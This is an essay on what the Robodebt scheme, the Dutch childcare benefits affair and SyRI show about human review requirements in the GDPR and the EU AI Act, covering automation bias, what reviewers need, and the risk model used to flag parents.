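# What government automation scandals show about human review requirements in the GDPR and the EU AI Act

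## What human review is for, and the two EU laws that require it

Human review means that a person checks an automated result that affects someone, either before or after it takes effect. Governments use computer systems to work out who qualifies for a benefit, how much a household owes and whom to investigate, and many of the laws that permit this include human review as a safeguard. These laws assume that a person who checks the machine will catch its mistakes. According to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), human review is fast becoming US policymakers' default answer to worries about AI in government. "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economics institute ZEW, told Andrews for *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that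 require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded from the available evidence that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and software vendors shirk accountability.

Three government programmes put the assumption in doubt. Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments. Its online phase calculated debts and notified people of them with "no meaningful human intervention", according to the royal commission report quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, civil servants had to review by hand the parents whom a system had flagged as fraud risks. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that they had no information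 about why the system had flagged those parents. The third programme, SyRI, was a Dutch system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. When it was challenged in court, the government stressed that it triggered no automatic legal consequences (Human Rights Watch, 2020), but The Hague District Court held the legislation unlawful because the use of SyRI was insufficiently transparent and verifiable (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*).

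### Deciding, recommending and selecting

What a reviewer can do depends on how the agency uses the system. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* lists systems that make the decision, recommend one to an official, guide the official through the facts and the law, or automate part of the fact-finding. Three uses matter most for human review: making the decision, recommending one to an official who then decides, and selecting people for officials to investigate.

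Suppose a woman loses her job and claims unemployment benefit. She still works odd shifts for a former employer, who pays her late, so in March she receives one large payment for shifts she worked in January, February and March. The benefit's rules count wages in the month she earned them, but the agency's system counts the whole payment as March income, which puts her over the income limit.

If the system decides, it stops her benefit for March and sends her a letter without any official having looked at her file. If it recommends, a case handler opens the file, sees "not eligible" at the top, and makes the decision himself. If it selects, it doesn't change her payments but gives her a risk score, a number or label that ranks people by their estimated chance of error, fraud or some other outcome. Her score is high, so an investigator takes up her case and may suspend her benefit while he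 looks into it.

The mistake is the same in all three versions, and it can do harm even in the last, where the system has only suggested where to look. *Essential Services*, a European Commission guide to which systems fall under the EU's AI legislation, includes the example of a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud before a case handler takes over. The Commission points out that the flag determines which applications face further scrutiny, delay, suspension or potential refusal. For someone living on the benefit, a suspension of a few weeks can do much of the damage of a refusal.

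### Before, at and after the decision

An agency can involve a person in the woman's claim while it is still gathering facts. An official who calls the employer, or asks her for payslips, learns that the March payment covers three months, so the wrong figure never enters the calculation. The agency can also involve a person at the decision, when a case handler sees the system's result and can reject it before it takes effect. Or it can wait until the woman gets the letter and objects, and then have an official go through the claim again, taking her explanation into account.

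The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises the EU institutions' own use of personal data. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it considers oversight of a running system the most consequential kind, because someone can still step in before the output does harm. That is true for benefit claims, but the case handler who makes the decision works with whatever the earlier stage put into the file. If the file holds a payroll total but not the dates of the shifts, the handler can read it carefully and still confirm the error.

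When review follows a complaint, the woman herself supplies the missing fact, but this kind of review reaches only people who complain. She has to understand the letter, suspect that the figure is wrong and be willing to argue with the body that pays her rent money. *Recital 58* of the AI Act describes people who receive public assistance as typically dependent on it and in a vulnerable position towards the authorities. The EDPS notes that many people will not know a computer was involved. If the system only selected her for investigation, she may not get a letter at all. Human Rights Watch observed that people had no way to learn or challenge their SyRI scores. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review for everyone affected by an automated decision. It also asked agencies to explain in plain language on their websites how the automation works,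 because without that explanation few people would know they had something to dispute.

### What a reviewer needs

Assigning an official to check a system's result does little by itself. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The reviewer must have a technical means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to overrule the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning that they are actually trying to prevent harm. The EDPS treats time and expertise separately. In a benefits office, this means the reviewer needs information, competence, time, authority and a reason to use them.

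The case handler needs more information than the result, because "not eligible" gives him nothing to test. He needs to see that the system relied on a single payment in March, and he needs facts the system never had, in this case the dates of the shifts. Guidance that the Dutch data protection authority published in July 2025 likewise says that human assessors must consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

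To be competent, the case handler must know that the benefit rules count wages when people earn them and that the system goes by payment dates. If he knows only the rules, he won't suspect the March figure. This is presumably why the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes training exercises built on a system's known failures.

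How much time he needs depends on the question. In an example from the EDPS, a reviewer can tell at a glance that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is committing an offence. In the woman's claim, comparing the system's figure with the payroll record takes seconds, and the two will match because the system took its figure from that record. Finding out what the payment was for takes a phone call. An agency that bases his daily quota on the quick comparison leaves him no time to make that call.

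Authority depends on confidence as well as formal rules. A case handler who is allowed to overrule the system may still hold back for fear of the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. The EDPS therefore wants the reviewer's task description to include the power to override the system and the power to halt it entirely, without reprisal, when something looks systematically wrong. Halting the system matters for a mistake like the one about March, because every claimant with late wages will have the same problem and correcting one file doesn't fix the others.

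Reviewers also need a reason to question the system. If managers count closed files, agreeing with the system is the quickest way to a good appraisal, while disagreeing takes the case handler an hour and may lead to an awkward conversation. An honest and capable official can therefore end up approving nearly everything. The EDPS notes that pressures of time, cost and profit shape a reviewer's intentions as much as personal values do.

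A reviewer needs all of these. One with plenty of time still can't check a result without the payslips, and one who has the payslips still can't change the result if a manager forbids it. Review is nominal when it exists on paper but has no real capacity to change the outcome. Meaningful review is done by someone who has the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result, and who uses them.

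The EDPS defines "meaningful" a little differently, as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. Improvement is a sensible thing to measure over thousands of claims, but it is an awkward test for a single one. A case handler who checks the shift dates, finds that the woman did earn everything in March and confirms the refusal has reviewed her claim properly, even though he has improved nothing. A review that agrees with the machine is still meaningful if the reviewer looked at the evidence and could have disagreed.

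Meaningful review can correct individual errors, consider circumstances that the data missed, and give the claimant someone who must answer for the result, but it can't make a bad system fit for use. The EDPS says that an agency should not deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly.

### Automation bias

A reviewer with all of these advantages may still accept a wrong result because of automation bias. The AI Act mentions this bias by name and describes it, in the wording of the European Commission's *Article 14* page, as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a system.

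Drawing on work by Cummings (2017) on aviation, the EDPS explains that once people accept a computer's solution as correct, they tend to disregard contradictory information or stop searching for it, and that time pressure makes this worse. A case handler who reads "not eligible" before anything else starts from that answer. He looks for the payment in March, finds it, and feels that the result is confirmed. If the file had shown no result, he might have wondered why someone on odd shifts was paid so much in one month.

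Laziness isn't a fair explanation for this. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which the EDPS quotes, points out that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. An operator who can't repeat the machine's work in real time can only judge whether the output seems acceptable. An official reviewing a benefit claim is in a better position, because they can ask for payslips. But by buying the system, the office still suggests to the official that the computer is good at the job.

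People also make the opposite mistake and reject sound results because they distrust the system, as Walter told Andrews. But over-reliance is the bigger worry for the distinction between deciding and recommending. If a case handler accepts a result mainly because a computer produced it, the agency has made an automated decision, even though a person signed it. The EDPS therefore proposes that organisations treat a system as if it operated on its own when officials rely heavily on its recommendations.

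### The GDPR and the AI Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's general law on personal data and has applied since 2018. It covers public bodies as well as companies, and its rule on automated decisions applies whether or not the system uses AI. *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* (GDPR.eu) gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as stopping their unemployment benefit plainly does.

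The right has exceptions. An organisation may fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. A benefits agency will normally need authorisation by law, and that law must include suitable measures to protect the people affected. Where the exception is contract or consent, the GDPR requires at least that the person can obtain human intervention, put her point of view and contest the decision. Human intervention is the GDPR's term for a person stepping in on an automated decision when the affected person asks. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes the safeguards more loosely, saying that they "may include" the right to human intervention.

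Under Article 22, human review can be a safeguard after an automated decision. Review before the decision can also mean that it was never "solely" automated, in which case the restriction does not apply. An agency therefore has an incentive to place a case handler, even one who does very little, between the system and the woman's letter. The Dutch data protection authority's consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) equates "solely" with the absence of meaningful human intervention, so on its reading a token reviewer would not be enough to avoid the restriction.

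The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its main duties on high-risk AI systems, those in categories that legislators considered especially dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights. One category covers systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant or refuse them. The Commission's examples include systems that make decisions, recommend them or flag claims for investigation. A tool that only translates the woman's application, or works out which office should handle it, is not subject to the high-risk duties. A program that only carries out fixed arithmetic may also be exempt, because the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page requires that an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate an output, a condition that Article 22 of the GDPR does not contain.

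The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. If the benefits agency buys its system from a software company, the company is the provider and the agency is the deployer. If the agency builds the system and runs it under its own name, it is both. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must tell the people concerned that they are subject to the system. Under the Act, human oversight covers monitoring a high-risk system, interpreting its output and being able to overrule or stop it.

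Both laws require a person to be involved, but Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that neither adequately addresses the quality of that person's oversight or their place in the wider governance of the system.

Article 22 of the GDPR already binds benefits agencies, but the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply to benefit systems from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, and disagreement over its content had delayed a Council vote, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported.

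## Robodebt: removing officials from the work of establishing the facts

Until 2015, Australian officials looked into suspected welfare overpayments before the government asked anyone to repay them. The Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, compared the income that people on benefits had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Each year it picked out about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. The overview of the Royal Commission's report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the procedure. A compliance officer checked the file and contacted the recipient to see if there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to give more specific payment information before the department could raise a debt.

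The case handler in the March example needed to make this enquiry. It allowed an officer to find out when someone had earned the money before the department decided that they owed a debt. Robodebt removed the officer's enquiries but still used the computer's comparison.

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), Terry Carney, a law professor, former tribunal member and early critic of the scheme, puts the total at 794,000 legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people. Once the online system was fully open, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, contacting as many people in that time as its officers used to review in a year.

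### How averaging created false debts

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight. The tax office's figures were totals that employers reported for a period of employment, and employers didn't have to state that period more precisely than the financial year. To get fortnightly figures, the department's system divided each total evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method known as income averaging.

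A simplified example, with invented benefit rules, shows the effect. A man earns $1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and earns nothing for the remaining 13. The benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. He claims it only while out of work, truthfully declares no income, and correctly receives $500 each fortnight.

His employer reports $20,800 for the year. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is $800 a fortnight, which is $700 above the threshold. On those figures his benefit should have fallen by $350, to $150. The system therefore treats him as having received $350 too much in each of the 13 fortnights when he had no work:

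$350 × 13 = $4,550

He owes nothing. Robodebt could also add a 10 percent penalty, which would bring his bill to $5,005.

Both the annual total and the arithmetic are correct, so an official could check them against the tax record and find nothing wrong. The mistake is the assumption that he earned the same amount every fortnight, and somebody has to find out when he worked to discover it. If the employer had reported that he worked only in the first half of the year, the system could have divided the $20,800 over 13 fortnights, at $1,600 each, and found no debt.

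The department left it to recipients to supply that information. Previously an officer had to establish that someone owed money, but under Robodebt the recipient had to show that they didn't, for periods up to five years earlier. The Royal Commission found this plainly unreasonable, partly because the department's website had said people needed to keep payslips for only six months. Some former employers had gone out of business, and some recipients didn't want to approach an old boss they had fallen out with or reveal that they had been on welfare.

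Reversing the burden of proof in this way was one of the scheme's legal defects. Carney lists two others: the department used average income where the law required actual income, and it did not apply the correct standard of proof, so its debts lacked real evidence. To charge the penalty lawfully, the department also needed to show that the person had failed to report a change in income. The Royal Commission found that officials seem to have simply inferred this from the averaged debt.

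### What staff could do in each phase

*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a staff guide from Services Australia, the agency that replaced the department, lists four versions of the programme. In the first, the manual phase of 2015, officials handled the interventions themselves, comparing the tax office's figure with the income the recipient had declared. They could consider an explanation if the recipient sent one. If the recipient did not reply, they relied on the tax figure to raise a debt and no longer contacted the employer first.

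In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of recipients made contact. Some letters went to addresses that were years out of date, and some people thought their dealings with Centrelink were long over. Anyone planning to automate the process could therefore expect it to average the income of most people it covered. The department went ahead without properly evaluating either the pilots or the manual phase.

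The second version, the Online Compliance Intervention, opened fully in September 2016. The department wanted most cases handled entirely online, with as little staff involvement as possible, because its predicted savings depended on that. The system compared the figures, calculated the debt and notified the recipient. The commission found no meaningful human intervention in calculating and notifying debts during this phase.

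The department still had staff, but it kept recipients away from them. It deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters and told compliance officers to direct people to the website. Recipients who logged on could make things worse by answering honestly. The man in the example would see his employer's name and $20,800, and confirm both because they were correct. Nobody would warn him that the system would then spread the money over the whole year. According to the department's own figures, by 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76 percent of those subject to the online phase.

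The software averaged income by design, but it also had bugs that could have been fixed. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Both compliance officers and recipients struggled to use it.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) recounts that the department paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements, after weeks of press reports about wrong debts. Employment Income Confirmation replaced it later in 2017, followed by Check and Update Past Income in 2018. By then the department had accepted that the online component didn't work, and it brought in many people on short-term contracts and through labour-hire firms to cope with enquiries. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring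 urgent reform* describes these workers as lacking the necessary expertise.

The later phases involved more people but still relied on averaging. An officer could correct a debt if the recipient produced acceptable evidence of what they had earned and when, but otherwise the department kept using the average. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that the Royal Commission also received evidence that Centrelink refused to review debts unless people supplied payslips or bank statements. In the example, the officer might have believed the man and still had no figure to replace the $800.

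The system could prevent officers from helping people even when they wanted to. One family told a Senate committee that staff had said of Centrelink's calls, "The computer is initiating these calls and they can't be overridden." The most the staff could offer was to reduce the amount owed. This account, from the committee's 2022 report as reproduced by the law blog barnoldlaw (2022), is one family's recollection and doesn't establish what every officer's screen allowed. But it is consistent with the Royal Commission's description of the system as "extremely rigid", which iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes. The business rules stayed fixed once the department had coded them, and changing them was not the phone staff's job.

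### Targets and warnings

The government had budgeted for savings before it knew whether the debts existed. The 2015 proposal covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years and promised gross savings of $1.1 billion. Karen Harfield, the department's general manager for customer compliance, told the Royal Commission that she had learned by about September 2016 that averaging was affecting more people than intended. She said senior staff resisted an overhaul because the budget targets required more interventions (The New Daily, *Top staff resistant to Robodebt overhaul*, 2022).

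Accounts conflict on whether individual officers had quotas. In YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme*, a compliance officer on an external contract says that managers demanded three finalised reviews a day and 15 a week. Staff also described daily public shaming of people who fell behind. The department's spokesman, Hank Jongen, denied that staff had to finalise a set number of reviews each week. If the officers are right, they had perhaps two and a half hours for each file, which is little time to review a casual worker's wages from five years earlier, as some files required.

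Staff noticed that the debts were wrong. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, wrote to the department's secretary, its most senior official, in early 2017 after the secretary had sent staff a message about the scheme. The Robodebt Royal Commission's exhibit list includes her email as "Respectful correction to Message from the Secretary". The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service* later quoted her with approval: "We should not be the ones stealing from our customers." The Canberra Times reported that her warnings went unheeded and that she retired in mid-2017.

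Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, had already expressed reservations about the lack of testing in 2014 (Macdonald's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (2023)). In 2017 Tyson Fawcett, a director at the tax office, asked the department to "cease and desist" from using the office's data until he had assurances about how the department was using it, but the department insisted on continuing (InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022)). Another compliance officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, sued the Commonwealth in July 2026, alleging that she was mistreated after objecting to averaging (Neilson's *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (2026)). The court has yet to test those claims.

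Taylor had nearly everything a reviewer needs: she knew the work, could recognise the error and clearly cared about getting it right. But she had authority only over her own files, so although she could tell the person in charge of the programme that it was taking money from people who didn't owe it, she couldn't stop it.

### Internal review and the tribunal

A recipient who disputed a debt could ask the department to review it. Luke Baker reconsidered contested decisions inside the agency as an authorised review officer between 2014 and 2017. He told the Royal Commission that there was "no rationale" for how the debts arose and called the premise "bizarre or magical", according to InDaily's *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission* (2023). The debt team used to send reviewers an explanation with each debt, but under Robodebt the explanation was missing.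 Baker said that the department gave staff no training in how to review averaged decisions.

Baker was in the same position as the case handler who sees only "not eligible". He evidently suspected that the number was wrong, but he had no account of the calculation to check. Reassessments could also be wrong. Rosemary Gay, a pensioner, had her debt reassessed more than once, and one reassessment cut it to $120. Four years later the government admitted that she owed nothing, according to tdunlop's *Robodebt was both a crime and a preventable disaster*.

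People could then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could examine the facts afresh and replace the department's decision. Appealing required confidence and some understanding of the debt, which the Royal Commission found "virtually impossible to ascertain" from the department's documents. Some people did appeal, and in a number of cases tribunal members set the debts aside because averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned, and so could not prove a debt.

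If the department accepted that reasoning, it had to stop averaging. Otherwise, it should have referred the cases to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, so that officials there could consider an appeal to the tribunal's higher level. Until mid-2018 it did neither. It followed the tribunal's directions in each case, obtained other evidence for that person, and kept averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore. The New Daily's *Robodebt commissioner blasts lawyer* (2023) reports that Commissioner Catherine Holmes later criticised the department's lack of response to the rulings during a hearing.

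The department could therefore obtain other evidence when it had to. Its officers had once done this before raising a debt, but under Robodebt the department did it for people who had already fought through an appeal. Carney told the University of Sydney (2023) that only 5 in 10,000 people obtained access to justice. Corrections this rare matter a lot to the people they help, but they leave the programme almost unchanged.

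### The Ombudsman and the corruption findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was better placed to deal with the rule itself. He opened an investigation in early 2017 and looked at whether averaging was legal. In-house lawyers at Social Services had already addressed that question in late 2014, when Human Services first raised the idea. They pointed out that the legislation required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might be inconsistent with it.

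Social Services instead gave the Ombudsman a newer opinion, from 2017. It said that the department could use averaging "as a last resort" when a recipient supplied no information, but cited no legislation or case law. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and said that Human Services had since resolved the concern by letting recipients correct the tax data. The Royal Commission found this explanation untrue, because the proposal had included that opportunity from the beginning. The opportunity to correct the data also couldn't resolve the concern, because an average doesn't become evidence when a recipient fails to reply.

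The Ombudsman decided not to question the scheme's legal basis in his April 2017 report. He criticised technical problems but concluded that the system's business rules accurately captured the legislative and policy requirements. From then on, ministers and officials cited the report to journalists, opposition politicians and a Senate committee as proof that the scheme was lawful. He raised the legality of averaging again in 2018, but the department persuaded him to leave it out of his 2019 follow-up report.

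In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. It made the same finding against Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, for intentionally misleading Social Services officials in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for a Cabinet committee. That proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would not change.

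The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. They included Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister. The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because key admissions they made to the investigation are inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was insufficient. It also made no recommendations because agencies had already carried out the Royal Commission's relevant reforms.

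The findings matter for human review because the Ombudsman had most of what the front-line staff lacked, including independence, time and a view of the whole programme. However, he depended on the agencies for information, and a senior official misled him. That doesn't entirely excuse the result, because he had the 2014 opinion before he published, and the Royal Commission called the department's explanation of it uncompelling.

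### How the courts ended it

Human Services finally referred a tribunal ruling on averaging to Social Services. The tribunal member had relied on an article by Carney to hold the practice unlawful. The ruling and the article prompted officials at Social Services to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. In August 2018, the firm gave them draft advice that the government could not determine someone's entitlement by averaging their employer-reported income. No one had the draft finalised or acted on it.

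Two recipients then took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, government lawyers advised Human Services in March that averaging could not establish the applicant's debt, because her income had varied from fortnight to fortnight. The department could have defended the method and obtained a ruling on it. Instead, an official finally looked at the facts of her case, recalculated the debt from other evidence and arrived at zero. The department's purpose was to end the case before a judge could examine the method that had caused the mistake.

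The lawyers also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. He advised in September 2019 that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady fortnightly income over exactly the period the employer had declared. On 19 November, the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts based on averages alone. The government settled the second case, Amato, later that month, and the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

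More than three years had passed since the online system opened. Carney contrasts this delay with Green v Daniels, a 1977 case about the government's refusal of unemployment payments over the summer break. The High Court gave an equivalent ruling within months, before Australia had built much of the appeals system that failed to stop Robodebt.

The government announced in 2020 that it would refund debts based wholly or partly on averaging and cancel any still unpaid. It refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people. Carney reports that the government had to repay or write off $1.751 billion in total. A further settlement in 2025, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026, added $475 million in compensation. Including other costs, that settlement came to $548.5 million and brought the overall bill to $2.4 billion. Some people who received refunds may have owed something, but the department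 had no lawful way of telling which ones because it had not established what they earned.

### Was a missing human the problem?

A popular reading of Robodebt is that the government should not have taken people out of the process. Raymond Sun, a lawyer at Herbert Smith Freehills, summed up the Royal Commission's key message as "There should have been a human in the loop", though he noted that Robodebt was not technically an AI system (IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*). The Australian Government's *Government Response* also refers to putting humans "back at the centre of human services". Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the commission treated the removal of human intervention as a key factor.

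The social policy scholar Paul Henman disagrees with the diagnosis. His 2025 article on the scheme is subtitled "Why Robodebt Was Not a Techno-Failure", and Carney cites it among work that blames an "overly responsive" public service, one too eager to give ministers what they want. Anton van den Hengel, an AI researcher, took a similar view in the University of Adelaide's *A failure of artificial intelligence* (2021). He wrote that the problem was "the policy, not the technology", which had very effectively done what officials asked of it, namely "to do something daft".

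Much of the record supports them. Officials knew about the legal problem in 2014, before the department automated anything. The manual phase of 2015 is especially hard to reconcile with the popular reading, because people ran it and still raised debts on the same unproven figures whenever a recipient failed to reply. The staff the department hired later didn't fix the scheme either, because they had to work with the same rule. The senior officials and ministers who kept the scheme going after 2017 had ample information about what was wrong with it.

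Still, I think it would be a mistake to conclude that automation was incidental.

The department's officers used to get through about 20,000 files a year. At that rate, the 866,857 cases in the original proposal would have taken them more than 43 years. Every enquiry to an employer took staff time, which limited how many people the department could pursue. Automation removed that limit. Carney describes Robodebt as little more than the full automation of an existing process "by withdrawing human investigation and oversight". Officers had relied on that investigation to distinguish real overpayments from mere discrepancies.

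How much a human reviewer could have helped depended on the work the department gave them. An official who checked the man's $4,550 debt against the tax record would have approved it, but one who asked his employer when he had worked would have found that he owed nothing. The official could then have cancelled the debt only if free to act on that answer, which depended on the law. tdunlop argues that if the government had managed to amend the social security legislation in 2015, Robodebt would probably have been legal. In that case, the official could have learned from the employer that the man had been out of work for half the year and still have had to send him the bill.

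## The Dutch childcare benefits affair: reviewing files without knowing why they were flagged

In Robodebt, the government stopped using officials to establish the facts. Officials remained involved in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, which is best known for the risk model that selected files for review. They reviewed those files and decided whether parents were entitled to benefits. They stopped benefits over small unpaid fees and missing papers and demanded back large sums, often from families who could not repay them. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

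The benefit covered up to 96 percent of childcare costs for low-income households and 33.3 percent for high-income households, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Parents paid the rest, known as their own contribution. Toeslagen, the benefits office of the tax authority, paid in advance based on the parents' estimates and settled up afterwards. A criminal group exploited the advance payments by bringing people from Bulgaria, registering them at Dutch addresses and collecting benefits in their names. Toeslagen was already under pressure to fight fraud, and the pressure grew when the case became a political scandal in 2013.

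### One application through the risk classification model

In a hypothetical case, the applicant is a single mother of two who moved to the Netherlands two years ago and earns €15,000 a year as a cleaner. Her employer lengthens her shifts, so she needs more hours of childcare and reports the change to Toeslagen. The office's software drafts a decision with a new total for the year.

Between April 2013 and November 2019, Toeslagen ran these drafts through its risk classification model every month before it paid anyone. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament dated 26 November, describes the procedure. The draft already held the mother's income, household and childcare costs. Toeslagen added any other data the model's indicators required, such as the number of people registered at her address. Other indicators included the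 distance between her home and the childcare, her existing benefit debts, whether she had a partner and, until October 2018, whether she had Dutch nationality.

The model had learned from thousands of past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It gave her application a score between 0 and 1, which was higher the more the application resembled the incorrect ones. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of applications scored below 0.2. A small own contribution was a strong indicator of an incorrect application, because officials had often found mistakes in such files. But the scheme reimburses low earners the most, so a small contribution also indicates a low income.

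Nobody could have given a claimant a simple reason for their score. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's follow-up letter of 8 December, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), the model weighed all its indicators in combination. For example, it combined the number of residents at an address with the number of children, because two residents might be a mother and child or two adults without children, which would be odd for a childcare claim. The ministry concluded that it could not say how much any one indicator had added to a score.

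Toeslagen selected as many of the highest-scoring files as its officials had time to review that month. It left out applications in which nothing had changed, those already under objection and those it had recently checked. The mother's file had changed, so it went to an official, and she kept receiving her old benefit while she waited for the increase she had asked for. A new applicant would have received nothing for a month, and sometimes for several.

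### What the official could ask for and decide

The official who opened her file knew neither her score nor why she had been selected. He checked whether, as the law required, she worked enough hours, used a registered childcare provider, and had paid her own contribution. He could request a few documents or complete proof over a longer period, as he thought necessary.

If the reviewer had known that the parent's childcare hours looked high for her wages, he could have asked for her new work schedule and stopped there. Because he didn't know why the file had been flagged, he had to search all of it, and each extra document he requested was another she might fail to produce. Parents didn't know what the problem was either. Amnesty International reports that when they asked which information was wrong or which evidence was missing, the tax authority consistently refused to explain.

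Until October 2019, Toeslagen applied the law strictly. Suppose a parent's childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit covers €11,000, and she has paid €900 of the remaining €1,000. The official could treat the €100 shortfall as grounds for finding the entire claim unjustified, stop the benefit and reclaim all €11,000. He had plenty of power over her, but practice pushed him to use it against her.

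Officials did not always cut the benefit when the model selected a file, though. Toeslagen's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* covers 26,054 reviews of childcare files that the model selected between 2014 and 2019. Officials stopped the benefit in 39 percent of these reviews, reduced it in 24 percent, left it unchanged in 30 percent and raised it in 7 percent. The analysis does not assess how many of the cuts were correct.

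A later sample gives some idea of how officials came to stop benefits. For *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), staff who had not worked on the model's selections reviewed old files. In 100 childcare cases that ended with a stopped benefit, officials had written to 92 parents for information, and 88 did not reply in full. Officials sent a reminder to only six of those 88, although the law required one and allowed Toeslagen to stop the benefit only after the reminder's deadline had passed.

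So most of these parents lost the benefit after an incomplete reply or none at all, which is weak evidence that they weren't entitled to it. Officials did much the same in Robodebt's manual phase. The ministry also admits that Toeslagen sometimes lost or misfiled documents that parents had sent, so some replies only appeared to be missing or incomplete.

Parents could object afterwards. Of the 600 childcare files from the model in the same sample, 67 led to an objection or a request for revision, and 46 of those succeeded. But few parents objected. The 26,054 reviews led to 1,619 objections, which Toeslagen took 118 days on average to settle.

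### How earlier decisions returned to the model

Toeslagen used the reviewed files as new examples of correct and incorrect applications, and the model recalculated its weights from them. If the official stopped the mother's benefit because she hadn't answered a letter, her file could become an example of an incorrect application. The model would then give the next single parent on a low wage a slightly higher risk score. It learned which applications officials rejected, and under the strict rules these included many from parents who had used the childcare and paid nearly all of their share.

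This feedback could also correct the model. Toeslagen added some randomly picked applications, which gave the model examples from outside its own selections. The nationality indicator also lost influence over the years as the model received more correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. By October 2018 the indicator predicted so little that Toeslagen removed it from the childcare model, after it had counted against those applicants for more than five years.

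### Who the model selected

The best figures on selection come from *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which the ministry sent to parliament in April 2022. It contains two comparisons for childcare benefit.

| Group | Without Dutch nationality | Income | Without a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 highest scores, one month of 2019 | 21.2% | 82.3% had a family income under €20,000 | 86.9% |
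| Everyone else that month | 4.5% | 7.3% had a family income under €20,000 | 14.0% |
| People whom officials reviewed, 2015–2019 | 21% | Applicant's average €14,948 | 77% |
| All recipients, 2015–2019 | 4% | Applicant's average €38,485 | 14% |

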